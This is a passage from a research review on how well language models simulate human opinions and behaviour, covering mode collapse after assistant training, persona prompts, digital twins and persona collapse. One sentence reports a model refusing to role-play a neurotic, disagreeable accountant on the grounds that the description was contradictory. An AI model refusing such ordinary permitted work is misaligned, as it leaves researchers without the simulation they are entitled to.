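Even people who write constantly leave out most of what they do, and they don't always report the rest truthfully. Suppose 60% of people say online that they gave to charity last year, but only 30% did. A model that learns from their statements will estimate 60%. Telling it to answer honestly makes it write more like people who admit they gave nothing, but that doesn't reveal how many others gave nothing but didn't admit it. The model could get the right figure only if its training text included other evidence, such as a report based on tax records.

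Anthis and colleagues argue that internet text reflects what people say online rather than what they do in the world. They add that surveys and interviews have a similar weakness, because participants often give answers that make them look good. Including a long interview in the prompt therefore helps a model simulate people who are missing from the text, but helps less with behaviour that people would rather not admit.

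In SimBench, models predicted stated opinions and self-descriptions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. This is only weak evidence that text records opinions better than behaviour, because the choices were hypothetical and participants were still saying what they would do. Models may also have done worse on the choices because they were too rational, which is Hu and colleagues' explanation for why longer reasoning didn't help.

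The remedy is to observe people and train on the results. Hu and colleagues tested Centaur, which Binz and others made by training Llama models on data from psychology experiments. This training raised the base model's score, but only to 8.5, while ordinary assistant training raised the same base model's score to 16.6. Experiments also cover only what researchers have thought to test, which leaves out most of what people do at home.

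### Views that are present but rare

Moral judgments on Reddit are a good test of whether models reproduce the views in their training text. On one popular forum, people describe a conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's degree, and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 of these dilemmas with 51,776 judgments. They reworded the posts and kept only those that a model no longer recognised as coming from the forum. They then asked each model to judge every dilemma as many times as people had, and to give its reasons.

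Models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. Across all the dilemmas, GPT models and people differed by an average of 25 percentage points in how often they called the behaviour acceptable. The gap rose to 34 points when people were almost evenly split, because the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

The reasons differed even more. Russo and colleagues sorted them into 60 values, such as honesty and care. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of those the models mentioned, but only 35.2% of those people mentioned. Nine of the ten were the same for models and people, but the models used them far too often. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

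A lack of text can't easily explain this, because models train extensively on Reddit, including this forum. The remedy is therefore to make the model more likely to express the rarer views. Russo and colleagues did this by giving the model a different set of values each time, drawn at random according to how often people mention them in disputes on the same topic. This improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%, although it increased the variety of values by only 13.1%. Personas based on age and gender did slightly worse than GPT models with no persona. Sampling values this way requires no new training, but it works only if somebody already knows how common the values are.

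Similarly, in SimBench, even the best models often predicted people's answers about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies less accurately than an even split would have. Both are common on the internet, and Hu and colleagues suspect that later training suppresses such views. But GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, so at least one model could predict opinions that a polite assistant would be unlikely to express.

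### People whom no text describes

Defenders of the conditioning view can reply that a model doesn't need text about every kind of person, because it can combine traits it has seen separately. Suppose no text describes a night cleaner who has no car and works across the river. Other texts show that night workers complain about the ferry stopping at ten, and that people without cars have little use for a road bridge. A model that combines these could have the cleaner ask the council for a later ferry, which neither group usually mentions.

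This is a good argument that a model may be able to reproduce a wider range of human behaviour than its text contains. But it works only if a person who combines several traits behaves as the separate traits imply. If night cleaners without cars have long shared a taxi and nobody has written about it, the model can't learn from its text that they don't need the ferry.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has combined two traits or repeated a stereotype about one of them. It might ignore the night work and answer like a typical person without a car. Researchers can check by comparing its answers with those of real people who have both traits, on questions where each trait alone predicts a different answer. If the simulated cleaner answers just like any other person without a car, the model has ignored the night work.

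People whose views don't fit their description are useful for this test. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) gives the example of a climate activist who opposes a coal phase-out because she cares more about a stable electricity grid. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards such unexpected combinations than towards expected ones. Xiao and colleagues describe a model that refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, saying the description was contradictory, although such accountants exist. These results show that models have more difficulty combining such traits, but not that they can't do it.

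If a model relies on stereotypes, its answers taken together will also show it, because a simulated person's traits will predict one another too well. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which personality traits were much more strongly correlated in models than in people. Wang and colleagues checked for misportrayal by using embeddings to compare models' answers with those of group members and with outsiders' imitations of the group. For several personas, including a person with impaired vision, the models' answers were closer to the imitations.

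Even a correct answer might come from a text about someone with both traits. The cleanest test would be to train a model on data without any text that mentions both traits, then compare its answers with those of real people. This requires full access to the training data, which the developers of the largest commercial models typically don't release.

Human data on combinations of characteristics are scarce too. SimBench describes groups by only one characteristic at a time because combining several leaves too few people. If three unrelated traits each occur in one person in ten, a survey of 2,000 people will include about 20 with any given pair and only about two with all three. With 20 people, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Researchers who want to test rare combinations will therefore have to deliberately recruit people who have them.

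## Whether assistant training removes the range or hides it

Most people who simulate behaviour with language models use assistants, so they can't draw on what a base model learned about night cleaners or people who distrust banks if post-training erased it. If post-training only made such speakers rarer, a good prompt or some further training might bring them back. If it changed what these speakers say, describing them better wouldn't help.

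### Early reports

In 2022, users of OpenAI's models asked an early base model, davinci, for a random number from 0 to 100. It spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. An assistant called text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. When they asked the assistant whether bugs are real, it nearly always replied that the question had no one answer. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the replies turned into nonsense before they became varied. The users called this mode collapse, a term already used for image generators that keep producing the same few pictures.

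They blamed text-davinci-002's strong preference for 97 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to earn high scores from a second model that predicts raters' preferences. But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. It had trained the model to imitate answers written by people and other models' answers that raters had given top marks. OpenAI did use RLHF on the next version, text-davinci-003, which didn't share the strong preference for 97. On four prompts for random numbers, a base model's answers weren't consistently more spread out than the two assistants' answers.

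That comparison used only one number. A model can have many plausible choices for each word and still always reach the same outcome. OpenAI researchers once overtrained a model to write text that a program would score as positive, and its stories kept ending in wedding parties, whatever the prompt. This might not have shown up in a measure of how predictable each word is.

### How a preference for familiar text narrows answers

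One explanation starts with the raters. People tend to like things more once they have seen them often, and they find a statement more believable when it is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore prefer familiar text to unusual text that is just as good. They call this typicality bias. (They are not the team behind NoveltyBench.) They write the reward for an answer as

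$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the answer really is. The base model gives the answer a probability of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. This serves as a measure of familiarity, because base models give high probability to the kind of text that is most common in their training data. Raters put a weight of $\alpha$ on familiarity. The last term is noise that depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't favour one answer over another.

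In RLHF, developers train the model $\pi$ to maximise the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it began. This problem has a standard solution, which multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. The familiarity term contributes a factor of $e^{(\alpha/\beta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\alpha/\beta}$. Combining this with the base probability gives

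$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, for example, the power is 2, and probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing by their total of 0.38 gives the third column of the table.

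| Base model | No bias ($\alpha = 0$) | $\alpha = \beta$ (power 2) | $\alpha = 5\beta$ (power 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.004 |

Rare answers lose the largest fraction of their probability. If a base model matched the council's residents exactly, at 70, 28 and 2 percent, a power of 2 would cut the share opposing the bridge from 2% to 0.07%, or about one resident in 1,400.

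This is the temperature formula again, with $1 + \alpha/\beta$ in place of $1/T$. An exponent of 2 has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5, and a temperature of 2 would exactly reverse it if the model chose whole answers in one step instead of token by token.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more familiar answer more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from the base version of GLM 4.5.

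This is good evidence that raters favour familiar text, but correctness is only one part of quality. A clearly organised answer may be both more familiar and more useful than an equally correct but muddled one, so some of the preference may be justified. The estimate also can't be used to predict how much narrowing to expect, because it uses the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

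Training can also narrow a model without any bias towards the familiar. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward causes the narrowing, and that the penalty for leaving the base model only counteracts this. Suppose a base model gives two metaphors equally often, and they earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9. With no penalty, the model maximises its expected reward by always giving the first. With a penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, the first metaphor's share is 73%, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it is more than 99%. The paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its probability during training, which leads the model to give answers in proportion to their rewards, or 53% and 47% in this example.

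The two explanations differ on which answer becomes most common after training. Typicality bias makes the base model's favoured answers even more common, while a difference in reward can make one of its rare answers the most common.

### Where in training the range shrinks

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. They compared a reasoning version, Think, with an ordinary assistant, Instruct. On each of 15 sets of tasks, they collected 16 answers per prompt and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

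| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | −62 | −38 |
| Learning from comparisons between answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Think lost most of its diversity in the first stage of assistant training, when it imitated about 2.3 million answers from only two other models. Its developers had not yet used any comparisons, so typicality bias can't have acted directly, though it may have shaped the two models that wrote the answers.

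Instruct's developers took the version of Think from after the first stage and trained it on answers from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, which means that much of the loss was reversible. Training on comparisons then removed about as much diversity as had been restored.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that were trained only with rewards, without the first two stages. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but none solved more than 61% of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

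Some of the lost variety was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was narrowing among correct answers. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained, and on two sets of programming tasks, 38% and less than 10%. Losing mistakes matters little to someone who wants working programs, but it matters to someone simulating a class of ten-year-olds, because the simulation should include the mistakes children make.

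On story prompts, which have no correct answer, the effective number of different stories among 16, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both Think and Instruct. A judge model still preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On the same prompts, Think's wording became much more varied even as the content became more alike.

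Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't solve the problem on their own. Their main evidence is that Think's answers stayed just as similar when the model answered without reasoning first. But users could change many other things, and asking for several answers with their probabilities, as Zhang and colleagues do, brings back a good deal of variety.

### Predicting what people do

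The largest comparison of base models with their post-trained versions does not measure variety. It uses Psych-201, a collection Binz and colleagues assembled of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw compound words such as "bunkpunk" and pressed a key to say whether each one existed. One participant wrongly rejected "seaplane".

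For each response, the model receives the transcript so far and assigns a probability to what the person did next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a 20% chance for the rejection of "seaplane" gives a penalty of 1.6, and a 5% chance gives 3.0. To score well, a model must therefore assign mistakes probabilities close to how often people make them.

Base models outperformed their post-trained versions in almost every comparison, across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. Binz and colleagues report the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. The difference was largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

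These effects are small. If the penalties followed two bell curves 0.11 standard deviations apart, a penalty drawn from the base model's curve would be lower than one drawn from the instruction-trained model's curve only about 53% of the time. But the gap is growing. For Qwen's instruction-trained models, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so a decline in their performance can't explain the growth.

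These scores also don't measure diversity. Random guesses are varied but predict people badly, and when nearly everyone in an experiment does the same thing, the best prediction has almost no variety.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found a much larger gap in games with several rounds. The researchers tested how well 120 base models and the assistants made from them could predict 10,050 decisions people made while bargaining, haggling over a price, judging a seller's claims or playing repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They correlated each model's predicted probabilities with what people did, and the base model did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Among the largest models, the base model's correlation in bargaining was typically 0.36 higher, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

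The assistants won 57 of 71 comparisons on one-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Even in bargaining, they won the comparisons for the first round by 61 to 32, then lost those for later rounds by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues think assistants predict how people ought to act. In a single round, people's choices follow the recommendations of game theory fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and respond to each other's reputations, and raters may not approve of this.

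The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where base models did better in every area, including choices about risk. This may be because the two scores treat overconfidence differently. Suppose 70% of people choose the first lottery in one problem and 30% do in another, and a model predicts 99% and 1%. Its predictions correlate perfectly with people's choices, but its average penalty in Psych-201 would be more than twice that of a model that predicted 70% and 30%. Assistants may rank the lotteries better while giving probabilities that are far too extreme.

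### Whether simulated people keep views of their own

Murthy and colleagues used two tasks for which they had human data to test whether simulated people consistently differ from one another.

In the first task, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" or "obligation". The score is how much choices differed between people minus how much each person's two choices differed, so it is higher when people are consistent in their own choices but differ from one another. The average score for people was 15.82. Murthy and colleagues asked ten models the same questions, with each model simulating 150 people, and none came close to the human average.

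In each of five pairs of models, one had gone through more preference training than the other. The extra training lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, a statistically significant drop but only 3% of the human score. Most of the shortfall from the human score was already present in the models with less preference training.

In the second task, people and language models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. From the pattern of answers, a statistical model estimated the probability that a population held more than one concept of a given animal or American politician. For people, this probability was 43% for animals and 69% for politicians. Preference training lowered the language models' figure by about 8 percentage points on average, and only a few models without this training reached the human level. Unlike people, the language models generally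 showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals.

The simulated people still contradicted one another at least as often as real people did. But unlike real people, they mostly didn't fall into groups with a shared view, so much of this variation was probably noise. In line with this, unrelated or scrambled sentences at the start of the prompt increased diversity more than descriptions of people did.

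Preference training didn't always reduce diversity. At some temperatures, a Gemma model with preference training was at least as diverse as its partner without it. All ten models had only 7 billion parameters. In four of the five pairs the preferences came from other models, so the study is weak evidence about the effects of human raters' tastes.

### Whether the rare answers are still there

If post-training only sharpened a model's probabilities, its most likely answer would stay the same. Suppose 60% of people take the safer of two bets, and a base model predicts exactly that. Raising its probabilities to the power 5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 would lift the safe bet to 88%. The average log loss would rise from 0.67 to 0.93, but the model's most likely answer would still be right for 60% of people.

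Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of options and found that the post-trained models' best guesses were also right less often. So post-training must have changed some of those guesses, and sharpening can't be the whole explanation.

The assistant model may still have the base model's knowledge. Suppose the base model predicts that 70% of participants will be hasty and give a tempting wrong answer, while 30% will be careful and give the right one. Training on correct answers might reverse those proportions. This would change the model's most likely answer, even though it would still predict the same behaviour for each kind of person. Evidence in the prompt that a participant was hasty could then bring back the wrong answer.

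In one task from *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), models were given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and had to predict the next one. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 12B chose the right answer 42.1% of the time, and the assistant version 40.4%. The assistant's main fault in this task was overconfidence. The penalty for giving the person's actual answer a low probability averaged 4.10 for the assistant and 1.50 for the base model. A penalty of 4.10 corresponds to a probability of less than 2%, and a penalty of 1.50 to 22%.

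In other tasks, the best guesses got worse as well. Across three families of models and a wide range of tasks, Sorensen and colleagues found that instruction training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. When they used examples in the same way in tests of general ability, instruction training raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. Assistants can therefore still learn a task from examples, but they are often worse at learning how a particular person or source differs from the usual answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction training may give models expectations too strong for a few examples to overcome.

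The repeated games also suggest that assistant training removes some of the range rather than hiding it. By the second round of bargaining, the prompt contains some of the person's own behaviour, so a model with intact knowledge of different kinds of player should have an easier job. But the assistants fell behind the base models at this point. This isn't a clean test, because behaviour also becomes more complicated once players respond to each other. Telling the models to act as a selfish, emotional or naive player didn't close the gap, and the base models still won at least 94% of comparisons.

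Shapira and colleagues nevertheless believe that assistants keep the relevant knowledge but express different patterns of behaviour. They argue that if training had damaged the models generally, assistants would have done worse at the one-round games too. This is a good argument against general damage, but a model could get better at one-round games and still lose what it knew about retaliation.

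### Training that restores fit or range

Further training can show whether the loss is permanent. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a Llama-based model already trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. On experiments left out of that training, it predicted people better than it had before the training, with an average $d$ of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This gain is about twice the typical loss from instruction or reasoning training, although the standard error leaves its size quite uncertain. So post-training doesn't have to make a model less human-like if developers train it on what people do.

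The benefit of Centaur's training may not extend to every kind of prediction. On SimBench's predictions about groups, it helped less than ordinary assistant training did. We also can't tell from Centaur whether the lost behaviour was hidden or removed, because its training supplied new information about people.

Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning to restore range more generally. They gathered more than 90 tasks that have no single right answer, such as predicting one person's opinions, writing poems in a given form or drawing numbers from a random process. Each training example contains several outputs in random order, usually after a description of the task. The model learns to predict only the outputs.

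The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it gets the lowest average penalty by matching its probabilities to the distribution of real outputs. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer which person or process produced them. The model goes through the data only once because repeated passes would encourage it to memorise particular answers.

To test the method, Sorensen and colleagues asked for 100 outputs on each of 22 tasks where a program could check the answers, and counted the different valid ones. The next table shows the average counts when the prompt contained only a task description.

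| Model | After Spectrum Tuning | Better of the base model and the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.2 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 24.0 |

The assistants mostly gave valid answers but repeated them, while fewer than 20% of the base models' answers were valid. With three examples in the prompt, the base models did much better and beat the assistants.

The tuned models also matched target proportions well. On seven datasets they were not trained on, most about human opinions and judgments, they came closer to the target than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons and did worse in one. The assistants were further from the target than the base models in 20 of the 21. The exception was a Llama model predicting draws from an urn.

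Sorensen and colleagues usually applied their method to base models, but they also applied it to the finished assistants, which bears directly on whether the range was hidden or lost. The table compares the results, averaged over the three model families. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between two sets of proportions, so lower is better.

| Starting model | Different valid answers out of 100 | Divergence from the target |
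|---|---|---|
| Assistant, no further training | 11.7 | 0.228 |
| Assistant, after Spectrum Tuning | 33.4 | 0.069 |
| Base model, after Spectrum Tuning | 36.7 | 0.069 |

After training on about 39,000 sequences, the assistants recovered nearly all the range that the base models reached with the same training. The test tasks came from different sources than the training data, so the models can't simply have memorised the answers. This is the best evidence here that assistant training leaves much of the range recoverable. It doesn't prove that any particular rare behaviour survived, because an average over many tasks can hide the loss of a few.

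The tuned models can't fully replace assistants because they generally do worse on standard tests of ability. When people judged Gemma's answers to open-ended requests, the tuned version gave a larger number of distinct, usable answers than the base model on prompts from NoveltyBench, but not on a second set, in which many prompts set requirements such as a five-word limit. Users of closed models can't retrain them this way, so they have to find out how much of the range a prompt can reach.

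## Whether describing a person produces that person's behaviour

To make a model imitate someone, most researchers use a persona prompt, which describes a person and tells the model to respond as that person would. Some descriptions give only an age, a gender and a political leaning, while others include the transcript of a two-hour interview. Studies of these prompts seem to contradict one another. In some, simulated people vote and answer surveys much as real people do, while in others, a thousand carefully varied personas give answers that fall into a few clusters.

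### Groups of people

Argyle and colleagues reported the best-known early success. They described respondents to the American National Election Studies by details such as race, age, ideology, party, churchgoing and interest in politics, then had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how each person had voted. For the 2020 election, held after GPT-3's training text ended, its prediction matched the respondent's reported vote 89% of the time. On average, it gave the Republican candidate a probability of 47%, while 41% of respondents had voted for him.

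But many of the descriptions came close to stating the vote. The model matched the votes of 97% of people who called themselves strong Democrats or strong Republicans, and assigning them to their own party would probably have done about as well. For independents who leaned towards neither party, the match was 53%, little better than tossing a coin. Political scientists also find these voters hard to predict, so the low match isn't entirely due to a weakness in the model.

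Current models are fairly good at broad comparisons between groups. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, given a few examples in the prompt, correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 83% and 81% of the time. Predicting no difference would score 50%. But a conventional statistical model that used only demographics scored 77%, only a few points lower.

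Other group-level results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a test on the European Social Survey in which naming the country raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages from −0.03 to 0.52, though results varied greatly between questions. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a fast and a slow method of simulating respondents with GPT 5.4, and the results of both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. The Pew Research Center, which polls Americans, says that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree.

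Wang and colleagues measured this lack of disagreement within groups. They compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people of 16 identities, such as Black women, Generation Z and people with impaired vision. For each identity, they collected 100 answers per question from each model and from people. Most of the questions were open-ended, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society. They also placed each answer on a five-point scale to make comparison easier. On that scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three points. By nearly every measure, the answers from all four models varied less than those from people of the same identity.

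Models playing non-binary people often wrote about how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. One real participant said it was a bit complicated and used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 made its text incoherent, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues compared four models with outsiders' imitations of each group on six measures, giving 24 comparisons per identity. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, so other people may write much of the text that names it. The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive,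 where identity made little difference to the answers.

These results are compatible with those of Argyle and colleagues, who studied votes, which have two main options, and whose descriptions gave about ten facts about each voter. Wang and colleagues gave the model only an identity, so all 100 answers for an identity came from the same prompt and could differ only by chance.

### Simulations of particular people

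An interview can capture differences between people that an identity label leaves out. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. (This is a different Park from the one who ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5.) An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story and views on society. Participants then answered the General Social Survey, which covers subjects such as religion, family and politics, and a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

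The original study used GPT-4o, and the researchers have since repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave the model different kinds of information about each person, leaving out the answers it had to predict. The table shows how closely the model's predictions matched the person's answers. For comparison, it includes a single guess for everyone (the most common survey answer or the average score) and the person's own answers two weeks later.

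| Information in the prompt | Survey answers matched | Average error on personality (scale of 1 to 5) | Average error in games (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| *Single guess for everyone* | 59.3% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
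| *Same person two weeks later* | 79.5% | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Demographics and short self-descriptions were hardly better than making the same guess for everyone. Interviews and survey answers helped a good deal in predicting attitudes and personality, but didn't reduce the error in the games.

The 85% that Anthis and colleagues cite comes from the original version and is relative to people's own consistency, as Hullman and colleagues explain. On the same scale, simulations from demographics scored about 70%, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026). Dividing the new survey figures by 79.5% gives 87% for the interview and 92% for the interview with survey answers. But it also gives 75% for the single guess, which uses no information about any individual. A more informative scale would put the single guess at 0% and the person's own consistency at 100%. Demographics would then score about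 5%, the interview 50%, and the interview with survey answers 67%.

Scores on that scale can exceed 100%. Someone who answers yes at random nine times out of ten will agree with her own earlier answer 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$), but a simulation of her that always says yes will be right 90% of the time.

Park and colleagues also found that richer prompts made the variation among simulated people closer to that among real people, but did not fully match it. With demographics alone, the spread of the simulated survey answers was 70% of the human spread. With the interview and survey answers, it was 87%. Simulated attitudes were also too closely linked. A single underlying dimension accounted for 43% of the variation between simulated people with demographics alone and 24% with the interview and survey answers, compared with 14% among real people.

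Too narrow a spread also makes experimental effects look larger, because researchers usually express an effect as a multiple of the spread. Across five experiments, simulations based on demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those based on interviews and survey answers by 4.9. Hullman and colleagues describe a larger replication of 156 experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that people had not shown.

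Three of the researchers on Park's project co-founded a company that simulates human behaviour, although they designed the study and collected the data before that.

Researchers call a simulation of a particular person a digital twin. One large dataset for building them, Twin-2K-500, contains 2,058 Americans' answers to about 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that its twins were about 72% accurate, or 88% relative to how consistently people answer the same questions themselves. But *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins' answers correlated with those of the people they represented at only 0.20 on average, and were only modestly more accurate than the same model's answers without any personal information.

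A simulation can have high accuracy and a low correlation. If it gives everyone the most common answer, it can be right about most people but can't identify those who differ. The correlation measures that ability, and a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) finds that models predicting personality often stay close to the population average, so a low average error doesn't show that they can tell individuals apart. These predictions are least accurate for people furthest from the average.

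Park and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing Claude Opus 5.5's answers with those of the actual person and those of a simulation that knew nothing about the person. When the model had only demographics, it agreed with the uninformed simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. When it also had the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. A twin can therefore be more than a generic respondent if the model has enough relevant information about the person.

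### Personas that cluster together

Interviews are expensive, so many developers invent personas by combining attributes. Xiao and colleagues tested whether such personas behave like a varied population. They built 2,000 profiles from 26 attributes, including age, country, social class, politics, hobbies and medical history, and kept 1,144 after removing incomplete and inconsistent ones. They then had eight models answer the 44-question personality questionnaire as each persona, and compared the answers with those of the people in Twin-2K-500.

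The table shows five of the eight models. Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person nearby, and local dimension is roughly the number of independent ways people differ from those most like them. Fidelity is the correlation between a trait's level in the profile (low, neutral or high) and the persona's score on that trait. The last column shows how far apart the high and low personas were, as Cohen's $d$.

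| | Coverage | Local dimension | Fidelity | $d$ between high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models had local dimensions between 4.6 and 7.3, about half the human figure or less. Their personas formed a few clusters near the centre of the human distribution, with none in the tails. Xiao and colleagues call this persona collapse.

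As Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100, the models' Coverage and local dimension rose slowly and stayed far below the human values. A likely reason is that the models ignored much of each profile. Five traits with three levels each can be combined in only 243 ways ($3^5$), so if a model answered the test from those levels alone, even a million profiles would give only 243 kinds of persona, apart from random variation.

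When the personas introduced themselves in their own words, they mentioned their gender 89% of the time and their country 86%, but their age only 30% and their social class 23%. This is weak evidence that the models ignored age and class, since a real person may not mention them either.

All the models with a fidelity above 0.9 had a $d$ above 6, which means they exaggerated the assigned traits. Fidelity measures only whether personas are in the right order. The easiest way to get the order right is to push the "high" personas to the top of the scale and the "low" ones to the bottom, with little variation within each group. For example, if the high personas average 4.7 out of 5, the low ones average 1.3 and the standard deviation within each group is 0.25, then $d$ is $3.4/0.25$, or 13.6, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen3-32B.

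Xiao and colleagues' comparison with typical differences between human groups, a $d$ of 0.1 to 0.5, is too strict because people in those groups were not selected for high or low scores on the trait. If we instead sort people into thirds by their own scores, and those scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a $d$ of about 4.1 and fidelity is about 0.94. High fidelity therefore doesn't require exaggeration, but Qwen3-32B's $d$ was still more than three times as large as it needed to be.

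MiniMax-M2-Her, whose varied personas fell almost entirely outside the human range, has the opposite problem. Its answers depend little on the assigned traits, as we would expect if many of them were close to random. A real person who agrees that she is talkative will usually disagree that she is quiet. A model that answers the two questions almost independently will often agree with both or disagree with both. Over 44 questions, such contradictions would put nearly every persona in a region with hardly any real people.

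Further training Llama 3.1 8B to role-play literary characters made its population narrower, cutting Coverage from 0.47 to 0.16. But on 131 moral questions, the resulting model, CoSER-Llama-8B, gave the widest range of answers of any model, while Qwen3-4B, which had the best Coverage on personality, gave the narrowest. We therefore can't use one test to choose the most varied model for another.

The study didn't include GPT, Claude or Gemini, and most of the models it tested were small. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a leading model can have a related problem, since Claude Opus 5.5 gave answers that were too narrow and too closely linked when prompted with only demographic information. GPT-4o, although older, showed little of this narrowing.

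### Describing oneself and solving problems

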